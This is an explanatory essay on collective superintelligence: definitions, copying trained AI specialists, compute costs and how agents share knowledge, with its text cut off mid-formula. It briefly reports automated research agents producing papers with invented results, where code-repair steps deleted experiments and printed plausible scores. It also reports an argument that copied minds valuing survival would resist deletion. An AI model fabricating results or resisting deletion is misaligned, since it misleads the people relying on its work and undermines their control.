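# AI collectives as a route to superintelligence: digital research organisations compared with human institutions

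## Collective superintelligence and the human standard it must beat

Collective superintelligence is a hypothetical form of artificial intelligence (AI) in which a large group of AI systems outperforms the best human organisations at almost any intellectual task, although no member could do so alone. Companies and scientific fields can already do things that none of their members could do alone. For example, aircraft manufacturers produce airliners even though no single engineer could design every part of one. Groups of AI systems might exceed their members by more than human groups do, because anyone with enough computers can copy a capable AI system thousands of times. Researchers disagree about whether such a group could overtake the largest corporations and research fields if its members were no better than good human experts.

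### Models, agents and copies

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called parameters, which developers set by training the model on large amounts of data. The models discussed here work mainly with text, which they read and write in tokens, units about the length of a short word or part of a longer one. Token counts measure how much work a model has done, roughly as hours do for an employee. The context window is the amount of text a model can take into account at one time. Current models can take in several books at once, but the records of a large research project are much longer.

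Compute is the processing power used to train or run a model. The compute used to run models matters more than it once did. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes "reasoning" systems that generate and compare several answers before choosing one, and that do better at hard mathematics and science when given more compute to do so. A model's capability therefore depends partly on how much compute its owner devotes to each question.

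An agent is a model running in a loop with tools to work towards a goal. The model reads the goal and a description of the situation, then writes an action, such as a command to run a program. Ordinary software carries out the action and returns the result, and the loop repeats until the work is done or someone stops it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes acting with little or no human oversight in its definition of agents, and lists delegating tasks to other agents among their abilities. Delegation lets agents form something like an organisation.

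A copy, or instance, is one running process of a model, and a model can have many copies running at once. Copies have the same parameters, so they start with the same skills, but they can differ in their instructions, the documents they have read, and the results of their own earlier steps. A collective is a group of agents that work on common or connected tasks and can affect one another's work. A million copies of a chatbot, each answering a different stranger, are not a collective by this definition.

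### Bostrom's three forms

The usual meaning of collective superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which describes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and can do intellectual tasks that people in practice cannot; *Superintelligence 5*, an online reading group's summary of the chapter, illustrates this with the difference between humans and other animals. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects, and its performance across many very general domains "vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system", as EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence* quotes from the book. Its builders can improve it by adding members or organising them better, and it is strongest on tasks that divide into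 parts that members can work on in parallel.

Bostrom adds that although the three forms differ in what they can do directly, they may eventually be able to do the same things, because each could in time build the others. Even a collective that was good only at work that can be split into parts might use that work to design a better mind.

Firms and scientific communities meet half of the definition of collective superintelligence, since they consist of many smaller intellects that together do what no member can. But Bostrom sets the threshold relative to the cognitive systems of the early twenty-first century, which include today's firms and scientific communities, so they would need very great enhancement to qualify. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* illustrates the gap. A corporation can design every part of a smartphone or sell coffee in thousands of places at once.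 However many people it hires, though, it will never write an operating system in one minute, which a speed superintelligence might. And ten thousand average physicists working together would probably have failed to invent general relativity, as Einstein did. The physicist example is an untested thought experiment, but it identifies the kind of task where adding people looks least useful.

If the threshold for superintelligence is set relative to the present, the same reasoning implies that today's humanity comes close to superintelligence relative to the people of the Pleistocene, as Bostrom accepts. Anyone who expects something dramatic to happen once a system reaches a certain absolute level of intelligence must explain why it has not already happened to large organisations, which may have passed that level long ago.

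Another argument against calling corporations superintelligent does not depend on the date. A reader's comment beneath AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* proposes that a superintelligence should make no mistakes that a human could recognise as mistakes, much as a strong chess program makes none that an ordinary player could spot. Corporations clearly fail this test, since share prices often jump when a firm abandons a policy that many outsiders had known for years to be an error. A reply objects that this kind of efficiency is relative, because a firm may perform poorly compared with a market, which pools the knowledge of far more people, and still perform much better than any individual. The objection seems right, and it raises the question of which humans a superintelligence has to beat.

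### Thirty thousand experts for ten years

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, gives the most explicit answer so far. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system about as intelligent as a single human, meaning one that matches median human performance on most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a system that outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. A system that matched experts on every task without surpassing them would fall between the two.

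Other papers set the threshold for AGI differently. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) uses a scale on which a "competent" system reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults and an "expert" one the 90th. The threshold determines how capable each member of a collective is at the start. Describing AGI as "median" can also mislead. Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks, since current models already are, so a thousand such agents would not resemble a thousand average people.

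One proposed standard for superintelligence is that an AI system must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, using the technology and accumulated culture of 2010. That group is about the size of an entire specialised research field or a large corporation. The system must also take less time, perhaps by a factor of ten or more.

If 30,000 experts work for 10 years, they put in 300,000 person-years, and the AI system has about one year to surpass the result. Suppose that one copy of a model worked as well and as fast as one expert, but without stopping. A year has 8,760 hours and an expert works about 2,000 of them, so each copy would supply 4.4 person-years of labour annually, and about 68,000 copies would supply the total in one year.

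That sum overestimates the collective because it assumes that research can be divided freely among workers. Ten years of research also contains long chains of steps in which each depends on the one before, and adding copies does not shorten them. To finish in a year, the system must complete the dependent steps ten times faster or find a route with fewer of them. The standard therefore requires some of Bostrom's speed superintelligence, and a collective that had only more workers could match the experts' total labour and still take more than a year.

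The human standard is also higher than any real organisation's performance. Genewein and colleagues use "collective" to mean the best that a large, well-coordinated group drawn from the whole human population could hypothetically achieve, "whether that is via the best individual or an optimally-sized group". If one Einstein would solve a problem faster than a committee, the AI must beat Einstein. Real corporations lose much of their effort to meetings, rivalry and misunderstanding, so an AI collective could outperform every existing company and still fall short of superintelligence on this definition.

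Limiting the human experts to the technology of a fixed date keeps the standard from moving. People become more capable as their tools improve, so if the experts could use whatever exists at the time, the threshold would rise with every advance in AI. They could even build a superintelligence and use it to match the system being tested on every task. Genewein and colleagues judge that ten years with the technology of 2010 would not be enough to do this. History gives some support to that judgement, since AI research as a whole started from the technology of 2010 and by 2020 had reached GPT-3, an early large language model that was nowhere near superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues also considered defining superintelligence as the point at which a system working alone does as well as the same system helped by a large group of humans. They rejected this definition partly because it sets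 a higher threshold, perhaps a much higher one, if people can keep using AI to amplify their own abilities for a long time to come.

The phrase "virtually all tasks" excludes systems that excel in only one field. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo plays Go better than any human but, as *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) remarks, is not competent at anything else. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is excluded for the same reason. Genewein and colleagues take their idea of breadth from the Legg-Hutter score, a theoretical weighted average of an agent's performance over every task a computer could in principle pose, with simpler tasks counting more. Nobody can compute the score, and they use it only to illustrate that intelligence is a continuum on which AGI and superintelligence are two regions far apart.

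No one will run the full contest, which would mean assigning 30,000 experts to one problem for a decade without their newer computers, then repeating the exercise for virtually all tasks. Evidence has to come from narrower comparisons, such as problems on which a large field has worked for many years, and a few wins there would not prove that AI wins "reliably" or on "virtually all" tasks. Even so, the definition is more useful than its main rivals. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), for example, takes as its minimum picture of superintelligence a great many AGIs, each much more capable than the top human expert and running at 100 times human speed. Hardly anyone would dispute that such a group would beat a human organisation, but it is an open question whether a group with ordinary members would.

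### Minsky's agents and Drexler's services

The DeepMind standard allows a superintelligence to be a collective. Genewein and colleagues note that one superintelligence might consist of millions of instances, and they set the threshold at the level of human groups partly to avoid defining where an individual ends and a collective begins.

The idea that intelligence might come from an arrangement of lesser parts is much older than language models. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, built *The Society of Mind* (1986) around it. At the end of the 1960s, he and Seymour Papert had tried to make a robot that could look at a child's structure of toy blocks and build a copy. No single method was adequate, and the machine ended up with hundreds of small programs for seeing, grasping and moving. In the book's *Prologue*, Minsky proposes that human minds work the same way. Each part,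 which he calls an agent, does something so simple that it needs no thought, and intelligence appears when the parts join "in certain very special ways". Today's AI agents are far more capable than the agents Minsky described, since one can write a working program by itself, but his emphasis on how the parts connect carries over to them.

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, applied a similar idea to AI as an industry. He pointed out that AI in use looked more like a range of services, such as translation or image recognition, than like the single agent writers on superintelligence had mostly imagined, which would improve itself until it surpassed humanity. Complex services can be built from specialised ones, and some services only coordinate others. Developing new AI services is itself a service, so AI can automate it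 piece by piece. On this view, the whole system could reach a superintelligent level, and even speed up its own improvement, without containing a generally capable agent.

Part of Drexler's account is now outdated. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, written more than four years later, criticises the report for neglecting foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which most current AI products run. Drexler's readers came away thinking that developers would train a separate model from scratch for each task in the economy. In practice, developers train one broad model and give its copies different instructions. A present-day collective is therefore less like a market of different specialists than Drexler's account suggests, and more like many copies of one versatile employee.

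Minsky's version has also been revived. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, report that some reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, produce something like a debate in their written reasoning, in which different perspectives question and correct one another. When the researchers amplified this debate, accuracy on hard problems rose. They also argue that every earlier leap in intelligence was social and that the next one will be too. As an example, they describe a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding their role in the economy, and write that the system "was functionally more intelligent than he was".

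### Faster, further and better at everything

The scribe's case supports a narrower conclusion than Evans and colleagues draw from it. An accounting system can do something its scribes cannot and still be useless for medicine. People discussing collective intelligence tend to conflate three claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

The weakest claim for collective superintelligence is that a group works faster than its members. AI Impacts observes that ten therapists can see ten times as many patients as one. But higher weekly output doesn't necessarily mean that a single job is finished sooner. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet. A person who thought and typed ten times faster would find the answer in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching side by side would find it only a little sooner than one. The same post concludes that a single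 mind with a comparable gain in speed could do anything a collective can, at least as well, because it doesn't have to divide the task and has less communication overhead. A group may bring more varied knowledge and approaches, though a fast mind could also try varied approaches one after another.

A stronger claim is that a group solves problems none of its members could solve. *Superminds Test* (2026) gives this a formal version. Let fᵢ(x) be the result that agent i gets alone on problem x, and let g be the result of the group, which depends on the agents and on the structure of their interaction, I. Collective intelligence is present when

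g(f₁, …, fₙ, I) > max fᵢ(x),

that is, when the group does better than its best member. Adding agents does not guarantee this, and neither does improving them. If the agents never read one another's output, they are simply n separate agents. By this definition a group that merely picks out its best member's answer has only drawn level on that problem, although over a long list of problems it may outscore every member, because different members succeed on different ones.

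Human groups do sometimes pass such tests. AI Impacts describes a 1932 experiment in which groups of four solved far more reasoning puzzles than individuals did. On the two puzzles that nobody solved, most of the suggestions that groups rejected were wrong, and the person who rejected a suggestion was usually not the one who had made it. In a 1952 experiment using the game "twenty questions", groups again beat individuals, but groups of four did no better than pairs. Both experiments used small groups and small puzzles, so they show that groups can outperform individuals but provide little evidence about groups of ten thousand.

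A problem can be beyond one person for different reasons. One person could not design a smartphone because the work would take many lifetimes and more training than anyone can acquire. General relativity was also beyond the average physicist, but more time might not have helped. Most of the familiar achievements of organisations are like the smartphone, in that they require more work and training than one person can manage.

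Neither of the other two claims implies that a collective is superhuman in general. Those claims, about speed and problem-solving, compare a group with its own members, whereas superintelligence requires a comparison with the best human groups across nearly every field. Ten thousand agents might together be far better at chemistry than the best agent among them and still be worse than one good human chemist.

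## Copying trained specialists

An AI collective that needs another expert can copy one it already has, while a human organisation must find or train one. Genewein and colleagues call this lossless replication.

A developer can turn a general model into a specialist by fine-tuning it, which means continuing its training on examples from one field so that its parameters change. A cheaper method leaves the parameters alone and gives the model instructions and reference documents to read before it starts work. In both cases, the developer can save the specialist's parameters and memory (the text in its context window and any notes it has kept) as files. Loading those files onto more computers starts more copies, each with the original's skills and what it has learned while working.

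The operator can also pause an agent for a month and resume it in the middle of a task, or restore last night's version after something goes wrong. Another option is to branch an agent, for example by saving it after it has spent a day reading a company's code and starting twenty copies from that point, each trying a different repair. Genewein and colleagues imagine a developer replaying many lifetimes of experience to train one specialist, running many copies while demand lasts, and then halting them without permanent loss. However, restoring a backup resets only the agent and does not undo its outside actions, such as emails it has sent since the backup was made.

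### The burden of knowledge

People acquire expertise much more slowly. The economist Benjamin Jones (2009), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"*, starts from the fact that people cannot hand over an education as they can a machine. Everyone is born knowing very little and learns at a limited rate, so as a field accumulates knowledge, newcomers must study for longer or specialise more narrowly. Those who specialise more narrowly have to work in teams.

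Jones tested this idea on 2.1 million US patents granted between 1975 and 1999 and the birth dates of about 55,000 inventors. The average age at first invention rose by 0.66 years per decade. Inventors working alone became less likely to switch fields between patents, which Jones interprets as a 6% increase in specialisation per decade. The average number of inventors on a patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33. The age figure is less reliable than the other two because the inventors with known birth dates were not a random sample.

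Comparing fields with one another gave a less obvious result. Where patents rested on a larger tree of earlier patents, teams were bigger and inventors more specialised, yet people began inventing at about the same age everywhere. In 31 of 36 technological categories, the average was 29. Jones explains this with a model in which learning a breadth b of a field whose knowledge has depth D costs

E = (bD)^ε, where ε > 0.

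People choose their fields partly by expected income and move between fields until incomes are equal. They are then willing to spend about the same amount on education in every field, so those who enter a deeper field learn a narrower part of it.

Every person who enters a field has to spend E on training again. In a later paper, *Age and Great Invention* (2010), Jones found that innovators who start later do not make up for it by being more productive after early middle age, so longer training shortens their productive lives. A collective of copies needs to be trained only once, however deep the field is. It can also be trained more broadly than any individual would choose to be, because the same training serves every copy.

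### The cost of one more specialist

Suppose that preparing a specialist costs F once and running one copy for a year costs c. If the specialist stays useful for a year, N copies cost F + Nc in total, so each one costs

F/N + c.

In this invented example, the fixed cost F is $10 million and each copy adds a cost c of $20,000. The average cost per copy is $10.02 million for one copy, $120,000 for 100 copies and $21,000 for 10,000. A human specialist earns $150,000 a year and had an education that cost $300,000. Spreading the education cost over a 30-year career brings the total to $160,000 a year for each specialist, however many the employer hires. The copies become cheaper than people once there are 72 of them, provided that a copy does as much work as a person.

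The formula also shows where copying does not help. Extra copies cannot bring the cost per agent below c, so if each copy needed $200,000 of compute a year, people would be cheaper at any scale. F must also be paid again for every specialism. If a field had enough work for only three agents, each would cost about $3.35 million, so expensive training is hard to justify for obscure expertise. It is best suited to widely needed expertise, where the saving in time may matter more than the saving in money, because training ten thousand new human specialists would take years even with ample funding.

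Cheap copying also removes much of the extra pay that rare expertise commands. Human experts earn this premium because nobody can quickly train another person to the same level of skill. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) argues that the premium disappears when AI expertise can be copied for the cost of compute. This holds only if several suppliers can offer the skill. A company that owned the only good model for a field could charge nearly as much as a human expert would.

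A collective is also less vulnerable to losing a member. In Jones's account of the invention of the microprocessor, two engineers had an architecture but did not know how to turn it into a working chip, and Federico Faggin was perhaps the only person in the world who did. A project that depends on one person can stop when that person leaves. If the expert is an agent, the operator can restore it from a backup.

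A firm's best engineer can work on only a few projects at once, but a collective can test many candidate agents and use copies of the best one in every post. The risk is that every copy has the same blind spots. The agent that does best on a short test also may not be the best at a job that lasts months.

### Shulman, Hanson and Patel on copied workers

Much of this reasoning predates language models. Carl Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) considers emulations, hypothetical programs that reproduce a particular human brain closely enough to do that person's work. Shulman's talk *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, given in January 2010, made a similar argument about intelligent software in general.

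People work much better at some times than at others because they get tired, bored and distracted. Shulman proposes saving an emulation regularly, finding the moment when it was most productive, and starting a fresh copy from that moment for each short task, then deleting the copy afterwards. When a job requires preparation, the operator takes a new snapshot once the emulation has learned what it needs. Shulman estimates that this could multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour. Language models have less to gain from this method because they do not need sleep. An operator can still apply it to them by saving an agent after it has read the background material and starting each subtask from there.

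Shulman expected more from experiments in education. A developer could teach thousands or millions of copies of an emulation by different methods, test them all, and use the best as the template for the next generation. Schools cannot run that experiment because their pupils differ from the start and they cannot return a child to the same starting point to try another method. But the procedure deletes huge numbers of copies, and emulations that cared about their own survival would resist it. Shulman therefore thought competition would favour "superorganisms", groups of related emulations willing to sacrifice themselves for shared aims.

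The economics in Shulman's paper draws on Robin Hanson, who had been writing about copied minds since the 1990s. If an emulation earns more than its hardware costs to rent, someone will profit by making another, and copying continues until wages fall to the cost of the hardware. In the formula above, the price of the work falls to c, and whoever paid F never recovers it. Shulman saw that developers would therefore need a way to limit copying, and that piracy would be unusually tempting because businesses spend much more on labour than on software. Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes a society built on these assumptions. Most of its workers are copies of a few hundred exceptionally productive people, and many exist only for one short task.

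Dwarkesh Patel's *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025) applies the idea to companies staffed by the descendants of today's language models. Patel suggests copying whole teams that have worked well together, so that a thousand projects could each have the equivalent of SpaceX's early staff. Copies of one chief executive could replace all of Google's 30,000 middle managers. The writer Gwern Branwen had asked why excellent companies do not clone themselves and take over every market, and answered that they are made of people, who cannot be copied. Patel argues that AI firms would not have this limitation. Rivals could then obtain equally good engineers, so a firm's advantage would lie in its private data and designs. Patel gives only a 25% chance that the essay roughly describes how such firms will work.

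None of these accounts rests on measurements, and one of their assumptions is weaker for language models than for emulations. An emulation of a great engineer would reproduce the whole brain, so it would include the engineer's tacit knowledge, the judgement and habits that experts use but cannot write down. A language model has only what its training gave it. Patel assumes copies of Google's best engineers "with all their skills, judgment, and tacit knowledge intact", but copying cannot supply that knowledge if the first agent was never successfully trained to have it.

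### Competition for compute

Compute also limits how many copies a collective can run. If it has total compute C and each copy uses k, it can run at most C/k at once. An owner who wants each agent to reason for longer about each question must run fewer agents or buy more hardware. Patel accepts that compute would become the limiting factor. He expects firms to spend the most on the decisions worth the most money, and suggests that Google might reasonably spend $100 billion a year running its artificial chief executive.

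Genewein and colleagues think a collective could grow quickly. They cite an estimate that keeping up Moore's law, the long-running exponential improvement in computer chips, takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Universities and firms needed decades to supply those people. An AI developer could increase its number of artificial researchers by a similar factor within hours by taking compute away from other work, or within weeks by installing new hardware.

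The faster option stops the other work. Training new models, generating data by simulation and serving customers, who provide the revenue, also use large amounts of compute. Genewein and colleagues also calculate that if effective compute grows tenfold a year, a little over a year of growth would allow 18 times as many researchers at the same cost. But they acknowledge that this growth rate includes rising investment. Their more conservative estimate is that better hardware and algorithms alone make a fixed workload four times cheaper each year. At that rate, an 18-fold increase on a constant budget would take about two years. That is still far faster than training people, though it assumes that the researchers keep using the same model. If the best work requires newer models that use more compute, part of the saving disappears.

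### Trained specialists and prompted roles

Copying gives a collective a range of experts only if the models it copies have different expertise. Genewein and colleagues judge that specialisation in today's collectives is "often superficial", usually one general model given different prompts, and that the gains often come from working in parallel instead. *Symphony-Coord* (2026), for example, reports an experiment in which a single DeepSeek model was given five system prompts (standing instructions that a model reads first), and software assigned tasks among the five versions as if they were separate agents.

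A prompt that only names a profession seems to add little. In *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance*, Orogat, Rostam and Mansour (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini data-analysis tasks. Their prompts called it a data scientist, a researcher, a data analyst or an engineer, or gave it no role. They scored most of the tasks by F1, a 0-to-100 measure of how accurately a model sorts items into categories. With every prompt, the model scored 41.9 on the Yelp dataset and between 65 and 66 on the Volkert dataset.

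Adding a procedure written by an expert raised the scores to between 96 and 100 on Yelp and to about 95 on Volkert. Most of that gain appeared even when the model had no job title, so it came from the instructions. A tool that summarised the data raised the best score on one dataset from 37.3 to 78.6 but lowered some scores on another. GPT-4o-mini is a small, old model, and stronger ones may produce a good procedure without being given one. Earlier research on expert personas is also inconsistent. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) reviews some studies that found better reasoning and another that found no reliable improvement on factual questions.

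Changing the parameters produces a more substantial kind of specialist. Researchers often do this with adapters, small sets of added numbers that they train while leaving the original model unchanged. An organisation can then store one large model and a small file for each specialism. *MoRAgent* (2025) uses a separate group of adapters for each of three roles within one model, partly because retraining all the parameters for agent work weakens the model's general abilities. In that respect a fully retrained model resembles Jones's inventors, who give up breadth to gain depth.

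Several experiments have compared training each role separately with training one set of parameters shared by all roles. In *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026), one agent searched for information and another wrote the answer. The shared version learned slightly faster at first, but the version with a separate adapter for each role overtook it, and the gap kept growing. Zhao, Hu and colleagues tested both arrangements on games, planning, coding and mathematics in *Stronger-MAS* (2025) and concluded that the better choice depends on the task.

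In *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?*, Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2026) organised small models into three kinds of team and trained them on mathematics and coding by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. Teams with a separate adapter for each role usually reached higher peak accuracy than teams whose roles shared one. But the researchers also trained a single model to solve problems alone and put copies of it in every role. In two of the three kinds of team, those copies did at least as well as agents trained for their roles.

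The exception was a team in which one agent wrote answers and another decided whether to send them back for revision. With a 1.7-billion-parameter model, this team solved 57.6% of the mathematics problems, while the same model trained alone solved 49.9% with a single answer. The evaluator had mainly learned to return unfinished answers, and the writer had learned to complete them on the next attempt. At the larger model sizes, a fixed rule that returned every unfinished answer did about as well as the trained evaluator, and letting one agent write a longer answer removed most of the team's advantage. Much of the apparent benefit of specialisation therefore came from getting around a limit on answer length.

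These experiments used small models, and roles such as "evaluator" or "searcher" are far narrower than a human profession. They do not test whether a model with the equivalent of ten years' experience in chip design would outperform a good generalist that had read the right manuals. If the generalist did just as well, a collective could write a new procedure for each specialism instead of spending F on it. Copying would then be even cheaper than the formula suggests, but the collective's members would have fewer real differences than researchers in a human field.

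## Sharing knowledge between agents

Copies of a model begin to differ in what they know as soon as they start work. If one of a thousand agents finds that a method fails, the others may repeat the failure unless they learn of it. Agents can share what they have learned through several channels, listed here roughly from least to most capacity: written messages, a shared store such as a folder of files, the full record of their work, the numbers inside the model as it runs, and changes to the model's parameters.

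People share knowledge mostly through speech and writing. *Professional or Amateur?*, a paper on how the brain prepares words for speaking, puts the information rate of speech at about 35–40 bits per second across languages. At 150 words a minute, reading a 100,000-word book aloud takes about 11 hours. Current models can read it in seconds, as Genewein and colleagues point out, but they write much more slowly because they produce one token at a time. Publishing human research is also slow, since journal peer review often takes months.

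Suppose an agent runs on a model with 8 billion parameters and has built up a record of 10,000 tokens, or about 7,500 words. Reading the record aloud would take a person 50 minutes and, at 39 bits per second, convey about 15 kilobytes of information.

| What the agent hands over | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| A 500-token summary | 2 kilobytes |
| The full record as text | 40 kilobytes |
| The model's internal state after reading the record | 1.3 gigabytes |
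| A change to every parameter | 16 gigabytes |

These are file sizes, and a larger file does not always contain more knowledge.

### Written messages

A message contains only what the sender chooses to write. The sender has to generate its tokens, and every recipient has to process them and hold them in its context window. If each of 100 agents sends a 500-token update to all the others, the agents read almost 5 million tokens in total.

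According to *Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation* (2026), agents in every deployed multi-agent system still communicate in natural language, because it is the only format that all models share. People can also read it, which makes the agents easier to supervise.

How well agents use messages depends partly on their incentives. *s³* (2026) describes groups of agents trained by reinforcement learning to solve problems in which each agent held a number its teammates needed. When any agent's correct answer earned a reward for the whole group, the agents learned to send their own numbers before checking their inboxes. When each agent was rewarded only for its own correct answer, more and more of them read their teammates' numbers first, and many eventually sent nothing. An agent's number helped only its teammates, so it lost nothing by waiting for others to share. Companies have the same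 problem when they pay individual bonuses. A developer can give all its agents a common reward, but agents working for competing firms would not have one.

Messages may also reach only a few agents. In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026), 50 agents with different personas could write to anyone on three social platforms. In every run, they communicated widely at first, then settled into a small number of lasting pairs. These agents had no task, so a working team might behave differently.

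### Files, repositories and notebooks

With a shared store, an agent does not have to decide who needs a piece of information. It writes a file, code change or note once, and other agents retrieve it when it becomes relevant. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) compares this to ants following one another's scent trails, and lists shared documents, code repositories, annotations and task queues as examples. Searching and reading take effort, and an agent learns only from the entries it finds.

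Several research systems already let agents share knowledge. *Agora* (2026) uses Git, the standard software for tracking changes to code, as a common memory for research agents. *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (2026) introduces EinsteinArena, a platform that stores solutions, partial insights and failed attempts for any agent to build on. The failed attempts may be especially useful, since human scientists seldom publish theirs.

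Schmidgall and Moor (2025) ran the most detailed early experiment, *AgentRxiv*. They built a server where automated laboratories could post preprints, which are papers shared before peer review. Each laboratory was a team of agents that read the literature, ran experiments and wrote a paper. Each team had to find prompting methods that would help GPT-4o mini, a small model, solve more of the 500 mathematics problems in the MATH-500 test. The model initially solved 70.2% of them.

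One laboratory wrote 40 papers in sequence, consulting five earlier papers from the server each time. Its best method scored 78.2% on the 500 problems. Without access to earlier papers, the best results were 73.4% and 73.8%, and progress almost stopped after about ten papers. The winning method also raised GPT-4o mini's scores on three other tests, including from 74.9% to 81.6% on a test of medical questions, so the gain was not limited to the original 500 problems.

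But this laboratory was reading its own papers, so the comparison shows the value of remembering earlier work, which one agent with a notebook could also do. Schmidgall and Moor tested sharing between laboratories by running three at once and letting each read the others' papers as soon as they appeared. These laboratories averaged 78.7%, and their best method reached 79.8%. Three other laboratories working alone averaged 77.4%. The 1.3-point gap between the averages is small for a test of 500 problems, on which a score near 78% has a standard error of almost two points.

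Sharing seemed to save time. The three laboratories reached 76.2% after seven papers, while the single laboratory needed 23. But if that means seven papers each, the three had written about 21 in total, so they did about the same amount of work in a third of the time. Over the whole experiment they cost $279.60, compared with $92 for the single laboratory, and they sometimes duplicated one another's experiments.

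According to Envisioning's *SwarmWorld* (2026), Pal, Wang and Buehler placed hundreds of initially identical agents in a simulated world with materials to build from. The agents designed devices and wrote the programs that controlled them. The researchers then removed the agents and tested whether the devices still worked under disturbances the agents had not seen. Most reuse of technology began when an agent observed an existing device, rather than when another agent told it about one. Agents could also run an inherited control program directly, whereas a human apprentice has to learn a technique before using it.

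Pal and colleagues compared these societies with the best results from many agents searching separately. The societies produced a wider and more resilient range of technologies, but isolated search remained competitive for the single best device. Pal and colleagues describe the result as "a bounded form of swarm advantage" (quoted in Downes, 2026). The distinction matters because research sometimes needs a whole set of working tools and sometimes only one proof.

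The results of a physics project were more favourable to sharing. *Agentic Swarms Discover Enhanchment of Fractional Chern Insulator Gaps* (2026) reports that a connected group of agents outperformed isolated agents with the same instructions, quota and tools when searching for models of an exotic state of matter. The paper attributes this to a broader search, the recombination of ideas, and agents building on one another's findings. However, the isolated agents' results varied greatly. In one search, one agent reached a score of 11.52 and the other found nothing that counted as a strong result. Each search had only two isolated agents, so luck could explain much of the connected group's advantage.

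### When copying discoveries narrows the search

*From Solo to Social Learning* (Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques, 2026) measured sharing more strictly. It compared agents that could observe their peers with the same number of agents that could not, with both groups using the same total number of tokens, counted across all agents. Each agent was rewarded only for its own results.

In the simplest test, ten agents each chose among 25 options with unknown average payoffs in each of 100 rounds. Before choosing, an agent could look at a peer's last choice and payoff. A simple hand-written algorithm earned significantly more when it could observe peers, so the information was useful. Three language models showed no clear benefit at equal cost, and they earned 30–52% less per token than the same models working alone.

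In 93.2% of comparable cases with GPT-OSS-20B, the option an agent copied was better than the best one it had found alone. But once agents could see a good option, they stopped trying others, so the group explored fewer options. Some agents also used so many tokens deciding whether to look at a peer that they had none left to make a choice.

Jha and colleagues then let agents write, revise and copy skill files, which are written procedures for doing a task. Access to peers helped one model find useful skills sooner and let another use a third fewer tokens on learning. With peers, neither model clearly outperformed independent agents at equal cost. By the end, most agents' skills descended from only one or two of the group's first revisions. The agents pursued separate rewards and nobody had told them to divide the search, so a collective with a coordinator or a common reward might do better.

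A shared store can spread false claims as easily as true ones. Schmidgall and Moor found that some papers from their automated laboratories contained invented results. Sometimes the software that repaired broken code deleted the experiment and left code that printed plausible scores. The researchers suspect that the system encouraged this by selecting the highest-rated draft, since better results earned better ratings. They checked code and outputs by hand before reporting any accuracy figure, but other laboratories could read a paper as soon as it was uploaded to the server. Human preprint servers have the same weakness, but an automated laboratory took only 1.36 hours on average to produce a paper, so several more papers could build on a false result before anyone had checked it.

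### Handing over the whole context

An agent can pass on everything in its context window: its instructions, the documents it has read, its reasoning, and the results of each action. A copy that receives this record can continue from the same point, which is how an operator branches an agent. The sender doesn't have to decide what matters, but the receiver has to read the whole record, which is often far longer than the part it needs.

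This works for one successor but not for pooling the experience of a large group. If 100 agents each have a record of 100,000 tokens, the combined record is 10 million tokens, or about 75 books. An agent that tried to read it all would run out of space before it began its own work.

Agents therefore summarise what they share, but a summary might keep the conclusion that a chemical reaction failed and drop the temperature, which another agent would need to judge whether the reaction could ever work. Liu (2026) observes in *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* that agents tend to treat compressed summaries as authoritative, so after two or three handoffs they can take a guess in the original for a fact. In Liu's simulations and runs with real models, arrangements copied from human organisations often did badly when they added handoffs that lost information. Systems did better when agents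 worked from a shared, durable record they could inspect. A practical compromise is to send a summary with a link to the full record, so the receiver can look up the temperature if needed.

Even a complete transcript of an agent's work may not teach another agent what it would have learned by doing the work itself. Genewein and colleagues cite research by Ortega and others showing that records of someone else's decisions can be "causally insufficient" for learning to make such decisions. Suppose a repair agent replaces a pump whenever a sensor that only it can read shows a fault, and the record omits the sensor. Another agent trained on that record would learn that replacing the pump usually solves the problem. If it later decided to replace a pump for no good reason, it might treat its own decision as evidence that the pump was faulty.

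Recording everything the first agent saw would remove this error, and software can record events much more completely than a human observer can. The record still would not show what would have happened if the agent had left the pump alone, so someone would have to try that to find out.

### Passing internal activations

A language model processes text as long lists of numbers, called activations, which it computes in each of its layers. For every token, each layer stores a "key", which helps determine when that token is relevant, and a "value", which holds what the token contributes. These keys and values make up the key-value (KV) cache, which the model reuses as it writes so that it does not have to process the whole text again for each new token.

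The size of the cache is

2 × L × H × d × b × T,

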